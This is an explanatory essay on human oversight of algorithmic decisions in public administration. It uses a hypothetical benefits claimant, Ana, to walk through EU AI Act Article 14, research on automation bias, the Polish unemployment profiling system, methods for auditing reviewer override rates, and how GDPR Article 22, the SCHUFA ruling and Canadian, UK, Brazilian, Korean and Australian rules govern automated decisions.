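Paragraph 2 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A supplier that sells to overworked offices can foresee that staff will accept recommendations without checking them, so it would struggle to argue that the office alone was responsible.

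Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, Ana's supplier could make the software show the address record next to the score and specify in its instructions how long a review should take.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

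| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in Ana's office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the supplier never tested shared family homes |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Her training includes convincing scores that were wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what 81 per cent does and does not tell her about Ana |
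| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant the allowance |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Someone can suspend all pending refusals while the office investigates |

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, if they consider it disproportionate.

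Point (b) mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions whether a duty to make people aware can be easily enforced. An inspector could check that the caseworker attended a course, but even if she remembers all of it, she may not have time to apply it with seventy files to clear.

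The office's own duties are in a different article. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as amended in 2026, has the same wording. Together, the law's two articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well. Neither mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and neither protects a reviewer from being penalised for disagreeing. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which an office could cite if a supplier's instructions called for more reviewers than it wanted to pay for.

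Article 14 does not yet bind Ana's office. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help suppliers comply were not ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

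Older systems have even longer to comply. Under the transitional rules in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If Ana's office doesn't change its software, it may have no duties under Article 14 until then, though it could adopt the list in paragraph 4 now.

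### Experiments on people who could disagree

Article 14 relies on people to notice bad outputs when they have the power to reject them. Psychologists have doubted since the 1990s that people will do so. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Refusing Ana was an error of commission. Staff who look only at the claims the software flags cannot catch errors of omission.

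Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2022, before most offices had any experience of chatbots. Participants made a decision about teachers' employment and received a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, 605 people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second study, of 904 people, found the same, but participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater tendency to follow the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly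 accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert.

These studies tested whether people trust a machine more than they would trust an expert, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that officials resist automation bias. A caseworker who follows a wrong score as readily as a colleague's wrong memo would show no bias by this measure, but Ana would still lose her allowance.

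Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

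Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent at its peak among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners that fades as they learn more. They may be right, but much of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The pattern is better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

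A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), dealt with this problem by counting the errors. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of those rounds. The researchers concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. Over all rounds, the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the civilians did. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while testing made little difference to how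 often the civilians switched.

Kahn and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the cadets' training explains this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice, they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are good at a task have less reason to abandon their own answer, and the larger survey had already found that people who scored high in practice switched less. An agency that wants good reviewers might therefore do better to hire people who could decide the case unaided than to run a course on the limits of AI.

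Both surveys probably also overstate how well human reviewers perform, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Ana's caseworker saw the score first. Offices could likewise hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. This fits research cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the best designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations are less dependable, since ones that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

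The "AI" in these surveys was only a label on advice that the researchers had prepared. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested a real chatbot, though stronger models have since replaced it. In their randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, after 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for those who got sound advice. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap arose because bad advice misled doctors and how much because they lacked good advice. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that training alone solves the problem.

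Better software may not solve the problem either. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has confirmed two hundred correct outputs in a row learns to see checking as a waste of time. If this carries over to current AI systems, reviewers will get worse at catching errors as the systems improve and make fewer of them.

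Reviewers can also err by rejecting a system's good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An agency that simply tells its staff to override the system more often may cause more of these errors.

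### The Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020) analyses the values built into it. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, notes that even a question that could sound open, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 predetermined answers. An algorithm calculated a score from the answers and used it to assign a profile. It put 2 per cent of people in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that people in profile III, whom the system classed as lacking "employment potential", were formally shut out of most job programmes.

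Formally, this was a decision-support system, because the clerk could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The lack of time and the fear of supervisors mean that two of the conditions listed above were not met. Clerks also lacked information, because the government had not published the tool's rules.

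The low figure doesn't prove that clerks trusted the software blindly. They entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen different answers instead of overriding the result. Most of the profiles may also have been what the clerks would have chosen anyway. But it would be surprising if 22 fixed answers to a question about someone's life produced a result that needed correcting less than 1 per cent of the time. The government dropped the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out what data the system used. The ruling concerned the legal basis, so the case ended without deciding whether the clerks' power to override had been real.

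For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often, they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the second most common approach, and deferring to it was rare. Interviewees may have overstated their independence, but her findings still count against the idea that officials inevitably come to approve whatever a tool recommends.

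### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green thinks that governments have been asking the wrong people to fix their algorithms. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human input to be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

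1. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably, even with training or explanations.
3. The policies therefore do not protect the public from faulty algorithms.
4. They do make such algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they could not otherwise defend.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

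The last step describes how a reviewer becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The fourth step is more original. In Green's view, a useless safeguard is worse than none, because without it the office would have had to ask whether anyone should use an address register to estimate who is living with a partner.

Green proposes making institutional oversight, rather than human oversight, the main protection. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Ana's office would have had to run a trial with its own caseworkers, at seventy files a day, and publish how many wrong scores they caught.

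The evidence may be less bleak than step 2 implies. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. These workers were experienced and had other information about the family, so the finding supports the list of conditions at least as much as it contradicts Green. He can fairly answer that most agencies have never checked whether their reviewers have similar experience and information.

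Johann Laux replies in "Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence" (2023) that institutions can be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Democracies already treat officials this way, with limited mandates, collective decisions and review by others. This approach keeps human oversight but supervises it. It is closer to Green's position than it may seem, since Green would keep reviewers where there is evidence that they help.

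Democratic review can become a formality too. Few citizens will read a 200-page justification for benefits software, and a council that has already paid for the system is unlikely to reject it. Approval before launch also doesn't help a person whose circumstances nobody anticipated, so someone still has to be able to look into that person's case.

Green seems to be right about who should carry the burden of proof. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively. It does not itself require anyone to measure whether they do, although this is not especially difficult to measure.

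### Measuring whether the reviewers catch anything

Suppose a large benefits office has software that recommends granting or refusing 400 claims a day, and four reviewers who must confirm or override every recommendation. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on 100 cases, each case gets 4.2 minutes. When the office's experienced staff decide a batch of files without the software, they take twelve minutes per file on average. At that pace, each reviewer can handle 35 files a day and the team can handle 140. The office would need twelve reviewers to examine every case properly, or it would have to choose which ones to examine properly.

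An official can do this calculation in five minutes without any data about errors. It proves that the reviewers cannot be reading most files in full. It does not prove that any particular file went unread, or that the outcomes are wrong, because some files may be easy.

Over a month of twenty working days the office handles 8,000 cases, and the reviewers override 160 of them, or 2 per cent. Whether this is enough depends on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the reviewers could be catching every error, but if it is wrong in 20 per cent, they are missing at least 1,440. A very low override rate, as in Poland, is a good reason to investigate further. So is a rate that differs between groups with similar claims, given what the Dutch experiments found about stereotypes. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by reversing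 cases at random.

To interpret the 2 per cent override rate, the office needs people to decide cases afresh without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. They re-decide all 160 overrides and find that the reviewer was right in 120. They also re-decide a random sample of 400 confirmed cases and find that 20, or 5 per cent, should have gone the other way. That rate suggests about 392 missed errors among all 7,840 confirmed cases.

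| | Reviewer confirmed | Reviewer overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 7,448 | 40 | 7,488 |
| Software wrong | 392 | 120 | 512 |
| Total | 7,840 | 160 | 8,000 |

The manager could truthfully announce that three out of four overrides were correct. But the reviewers caught only 120 of about 512 errors, or 23 per cent, and added 40 of their own, so the number of wrong decisions fell only to about 432. Four people worked for a month to prevent about 80 errors on balance. That helps those 80 claimants, but it is not what the public would understand by "a human checks every decision".

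The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 400 cases. With 20 errors in that sample, the true error rate among confirmed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, which puts the share of errors caught between 17 and 32 per cent. Even at the top of that range, about two-thirds of the errors got through. At twelve minutes a file, the audit would take 112 hours, or sixteen working days for one person. The office has to keep the records that make the audit possible, and Article 26 will require deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months.

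The office can also plant errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray picture. The office could slip five invented files a day into the queue, each with a wrong recommendation that a careful reader could detect, for example because the file mentions that the applicant's brother lives with her. That makes 100 test files over the month. If the reviewers catch 30, the result agrees with the audit, and the office gets it sooner because it knows the right answers in advance.

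If the test files are too obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are, and reviewers who can recognise them will save their attention for the tests. The office must also make sure that the files don't cause letters to be sent or count towards anyone's workload target. Twenty-five test files per reviewer are too few to rank the four reviewers, and using the results to discipline staff would bring back the penalty that the office was supposed to remove.

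None of this explains why the reviewers miss so much. They may lack time or information, or trust the software too much. The office can test whether they lack time by giving them twelve minutes per case for a randomly chosen part of the caseload, with extra staff to cover the rest, and comparing the share of planted errors they catch. If the share rises from 30 to 60 per cent, lack of time was a large part of the problem. If it stays at 30, hiring eight more reviewers would waste money, and the office should look at the screen, the training or the software.

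All these figures except the planted errors depend on the auditors' judgement. The auditors work from the same files as the reviewers, so if nothing in the file mentions a brother, they will confirm the refusal too. Successful appeals can reveal some of these cases, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. To find the rest, the office would have to telephone a random sample of the people it turned down.

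## Setting national rules for automated public decisions

Most laws do not require an office to telephone people it turned down to find out how often it was wrong. Legislators have concentrated instead on which decisions software may make alone, who approves a system, what the office tells people, what reasons it owes them and who hears the appeal.

### Which decisions software may make alone

National rules usually allow or forbid full automation according to whether a decision involves discretion. Since 2017, Germany's federal law on administrative procedure has let an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits this and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. South Korea put a similar rule in its General Act on Public Administration in 2021 and made clear that it covers AI. Under such a rule, software may calculate Ana's allowance from her declared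 income. It is less clear whether software may also decide that she lives with a partner. That question has a right answer, so legally it may involve no discretion, but somebody has to weigh evidence to answer it. The test in Germany's code for social benefits is whether anything about the individual case calls for an official, which suits Ana's case better.

The French rules also depend on how the software works. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This bars the kind of machine Matthias worried about from making such decisions alone.

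Another option is to automate only approvals. Canada's immigration department lets software approve the eligibility part of some visitor visa applications and leaves refusals to officers. An officer might still take the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign, so the department has to keep that information from influencing the refusal. Ana's office could do the same by letting software grant the clear cases and passing on the rest without a score.

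The GDPR draws its line by how automated a decision is and how much it matters. Article 22 has four paragraphs:

1. People have a right not to face decisions that software makes on its own, for instance by profiling them, where those decisions have legal effects for them or a similarly significant impact.
2. This does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.
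3. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
4. Even then, the decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as data about health or sexual orientation, without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

A benefits office has no contract with Ana, and consent means little from someone who needs the money, so in practice the office needs a law authorising the automated decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law, so Ana depends on the safeguards her own parliament wrote. Paragraph 4 may matter too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated the name of someone's partner as data that can reveal sexual orientation, and software that guesses whether a woman has a partner produces similar data.

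### When a score is already the decision

The word "solely" seemed to let an office avoid these rules by having a person click to approve the decision. The SCHUFA case made that harder. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court called OQ, after a poor report from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it gave the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether that was right.

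The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was plainly automated. For the effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it.

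The CJEU reasoned mainly that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could get no explanation from SCHUFA, which had formally decided nothing, or from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked. The ruling also settled an old dispute about paragraph 1. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains, the paragraph is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The CJEU added that a national law authorising such decisions must itself provide for human intervention and a way to contest them, which largely makes up for the omission in paragraph 3.

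OQ had not yet won the case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had determined this refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using it.

SCHUFA concerned two companies, but its reasoning carries over to public bodies fairly easily. If Ana's caseworker confirms nearly every score, the office draws strongly on the software, and the caseworker's click should not take the refusal outside Article 22. It is unclear how strongly an office must draw on the software for the article to apply. In SCHUFA, following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, and the Polish job centres, where clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, would probably qualify. An office whose staff overturn a fifth of the recommendations could argue that it does not draw strongly on them, and its override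 records would then be evidence in court.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus on data law, a separate proposal from the AI omnibus that postponed parts of the AI Act. The new text would have said that a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing, but still only in the same three cases. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

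AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automation could become the default and human review a formality. AK Europa's objection seems overstated, because a rule that decisions may be automated "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids automation in all other cases. It arguably does so more plainly than the present wording, which not everyone accepted as a prohibition until a court ruled on it. The contract clause would loosen the rules, but mostly for lenders, insurers and employers, since a benefits office would need a law either way.

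Member states resisted the rewrite. The first compromise draft appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, restored the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Its explanatory recital seems to keep the Commission's point about contracts. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, recorded no further change to the article. According to the note, the lack of an impact assessment had also made the whole proposal harder to examine.

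On 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating mandate. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes its provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the exact wording has to be checked in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26. The mandate is not law, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to work through and no position yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate and that Parliament should be ready in February. Until the two sides agree, the present Article 22 applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

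### Who approves the system

Canada has one of the most detailed approval procedures. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 for federal departments. The directive covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so it applies whether or not the official who approved a decision actually reviewed it. Before launching a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The answers produce a risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, and this percentage sets the system's impact level.

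| Level | Risk score | Expected effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | Software may |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, permanent | A human |

A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head (the department's most senior civil servant), and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. From Level II upwards, the department must also have experts review the system and must publish at least a summary of their findings.

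Under the scoring rules, a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards may take 15 per cent off its risk score. This moves a system at 55 per cent from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. A department can therefore drop the most important safeguard, the human decision, by promising enough of the others, although rewarding safeguards is reasonable in itself. The department's own staff also fill in the questionnaire, and they usually want the system.

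Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the process in which the body will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who will be affected, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what the body will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The body must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices the Act, but doesn't need its approval to start using the system. Article 27 requires only a description of the human oversight, whereas Ben Green would want evidence that it works.

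Article 26 sets duties that apply after launch. Besides those on staffing and logs, the office must follow the supplier's instructions and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend the system and report the problem. A public body may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. The rule on input data matters most for Ana's office. An address register that doesn't record relationships is a poor basis for finding undeclared partners, and if the office supplies the register data itself, it could no longer treat this as the supplier's problem.

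These duties, like those in Article 14, will apply from December 2027 to new benefits software and by August 2030 to software that public bodies already use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 26 and 27.

### What the office tells people

A person who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask about it. Canadian departments must give notice before the decision, through whatever channel people use to apply. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. French law has the toughest penalty. Since July 2020, a fully automated administrative decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm.

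Australia's version is much weaker. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to its Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decision they make by computer program, or with substantial help from one, and what personal information those programs use. Ana would have to read the policy to find out that the office scores lone parents, and she still wouldn't know that it had scored her.

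The data omnibus would excuse some small businesses from giving customers information they probably already have. According to Agence Europe, the revised text rules out this exemption in relations with public authorities, apparently because its drafters saw a danger for citizens.

### What reasons the office owes

The leading case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract worth ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK a poor risk by automated means. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the rating, and a federal court confirmed that the agency had explained too little. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing this decision but refused to, because it considered that the agency had already said enough. CK went to court again, and that court referred questions to the CJEU.

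On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach this result. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

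The company had also claimed trade secret protection. The CJEU ruled that the company must show the disputed material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case. National law may not categorically exclude the explanation.

If the office follows this ruling, it tells Ana that the second adult at her address raised her score, which would otherwise have been below 75 per cent. She then knows to send proof that he is her brother. This kind of explanation shows her how to get a different result, but it doesn't show that the model works well. If the estimate depends on thirty factors, the office can also choose the ones that make the estimate look sensible, so the tribunal still needs the error figures.

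Officials also have to check outputs that come from another authority before acting on them. In a speech on automated decisions and EU case law, Biltgen (2024) recalled the case of two foreigners married to EU citizens. Germany had entered them in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, without saying why, and Spain turned them away because of the entries. The CJEU held in 2006 that Spain should first have checked whether the two posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A caseworker who confirms a score without being able to find out the reasons for it is in much the same position as those Spanish officials.

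The right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on the decision being automated in the SCHUFA sense. Article 86 of the AI Act helps people whose cases fall outside that definition, because it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a caseworker genuinely considered the file. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

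It is debatable whether people can use Article 86 yet. The article is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in those sections, so an office could argue that no benefits software is legally high-risk until December 2027. The office's reading of the text is probably the better one, though giving the explanation anyway would burden it very little.

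### Who hears the appeal

Britain has moved most of the protection to the stage after a decision is made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with effect from 5 February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute much of what the EU's Court of Justice had to work out in SCHUFA. The Act keeps the general prohibition only for decisions that use sensitive data. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

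The argument for having people review only disputed decisions is that most automated decisions are right. This is a good argument if people who are wrongly refused complain, but many don't. A claimant who assumes the office knows best is helped more by a rule that someone must read the file before the decision than by a right to object.

In Brazil, people can ask for a review of an automated decision, but another program may carry it out, so the right can amount to little. The 2018 data protection law originally required a human to do the review. A presidential measure removed that requirement, Congress restored it, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019, partly because of the burden on start-ups. If an organisation withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

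Since 2024, South Korea's data protection law has given people the right to refuse a fully automated decision, such as a lender's, or demand an explanation of it. The right does not cover the automated administrative acts that the General Act permits. People have to challenge those acts through ordinary administrative appeals.

People can appeal only against something the law counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a tax office letter, generated from a template, that appeared to let him settle his debt for a lump sum without further interest. The tax office later demanded the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The same reasoning could prevent someone from appealing against a computer's refusal. Australian social security law avoids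 this problem by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's Secretary, its most senior official.

### Who answers under each model

The human who intervenes usually works for the office that made the decision. The forum Bovens describes is more likely to be a tribunal or a regulator, and these regimes differ in whom it can summon.

| Regime | Who answers | How |
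|---|---|---|
| EU | The institution | As "controller" under the GDPR and "deployer" under the AI Act. The staff who oversee the system owe their duties to the office |
| Canada | An office | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone the deputy head names |
| United Kingdom | The institution, and partly an office | The department is the controller. Benefits law also allows decisions by a computer "for whose operation" an officer is responsible |
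| Australia | An office | The Secretary, for social security decisions. Government AI policy adds an accountable official in each agency |
| South Korea | The institution | The administrative authority that issued the act |
| Brazil | The institution | The controller |

Ana would not get the name of a person under any of these regimes. Canada's comes closest, since it makes one senior official with power over the programme responsible for completing the assessment, testing the data and arranging the explanation. This is better than naming the caseworker, who would be an easy scapegoat.

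Australia is still working out its wider rules. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in 2023 that the government legislate for automated decisions. People would get a plain explanation and a clear path to review, experts would be able to scrutinise the algorithms, and a new or existing body would monitor and audit the systems. Disclosure in a privacy policy provides only a small part of what the commission recommended. The government accepted the recommendation, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework in November 2024.

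### Ana's refusal under two regimes

Suppose Ana's office is in an EU country and introduces its software in 2028, when the AI Act applies in full. The first check is whether any statute authorises automated refusals. If none does and the caseworkers confirm nearly every score, the refusal was unlawful from the start, even though Ana never objected to automation.

If there is a statute, the office should have completed its Article 27 assessment before launch. A competent assessment would have listed people who live with relatives among those at risk. The office has to tell Ana that it used the system and, when she asks, explain the result in the way the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires. She can complain to the data protection authority about the processing and appeal to the benefits tribunal about the money. She may need to do both, because the tribunal can restore the allowance but may have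 no power over the 75 per cent threshold, which the data protection authority could order the office to stop using.

If a Canadian federal department ran the same scheme, the impact level would determine whether software could refuse people on its own. Two officials could answer the same questionnaire honestly and reach different levels. One who regarded a refusal as reversible, because a successful appeal brings back-payments, would arrive at Level II, which allows software to refuse people alone. Another who considered how a lone parent would pay the rent in the meantime would arrive at Level III, where a human must make the final decision.

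At either level, the assistant deputy minister is responsible for the assessment and the department publishes it, so an advice centre could find it and dispute the classification. Ana learns about the software when she applies. The explanation comes with the refusal letter, because the directive requires one for every denied benefit from Level II upwards. The department must also tell her how to challenge the decision. But the directive is an internal government policy, and breaches are mainly a matter for the department and the Treasury Board, so in an appeal Ana would argue that the decision was wrong or unfair and use the published assessment as evidence.

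The European rules give more than the Canadian ones to people who complain, but less to people who do nothing. European offices could easily copy Canada's automatic explanation, because they already have to be able to produce one on request.

### Whether public bodies comply

The best compliance figures come from the Netherlands, because an auditor counted the systems before checking how many were registered. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems, in use or under trial, at 70 central government bodies. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public algorithm register, and the bodies had no risk assessment to show for more than half of them. Many were small internal tools, and registration was not yet compulsory for all systems, so an unregistered system did not necessarily break the law. But with so few registered, a citizen who searched the register and found nothing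 had little evidence that no system was in use.

Britain made its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that it contained only 33 records in January 2025. The number has grown since, but there is no separate count of the systems in use, so nobody can say what share is missing.

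In 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. The federal government had by then published around 20 impact assessments. Some of the 303 tools make no decisions about people, belong to other levels of government or predate the directive, but these exceptions probably don't explain the whole gap. In November 2025 the government launched an official register of more than 400 AI systems, which anyone can now compare with the published assessments.

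A missing entry is easy to detect, but it is harder to know whether an existing assessment changed anything. The best evidence would be a list of systems that agencies abandoned or redesigned because of an assessment's findings, and none of these regimes requires agencies to publish one.

### Too much burden or too little enforcement

Companies and many officials think there are already too many rules. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by technology and medical-device associations among others, describes the EU's digital rules as "overlapping, fragmented, and often contradictory". An EU benefits office may soon need a data protection assessment, a fundamental rights assessment and a database entry for one piece of software, which gives the complaint some support. The Commission estimates that its omnibus could save businesses up to 5 billion euros by 2029 and public administrations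 a further 1 billion, according to NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*. Those figures cover the whole package and don't isolate the cost of Article 22.

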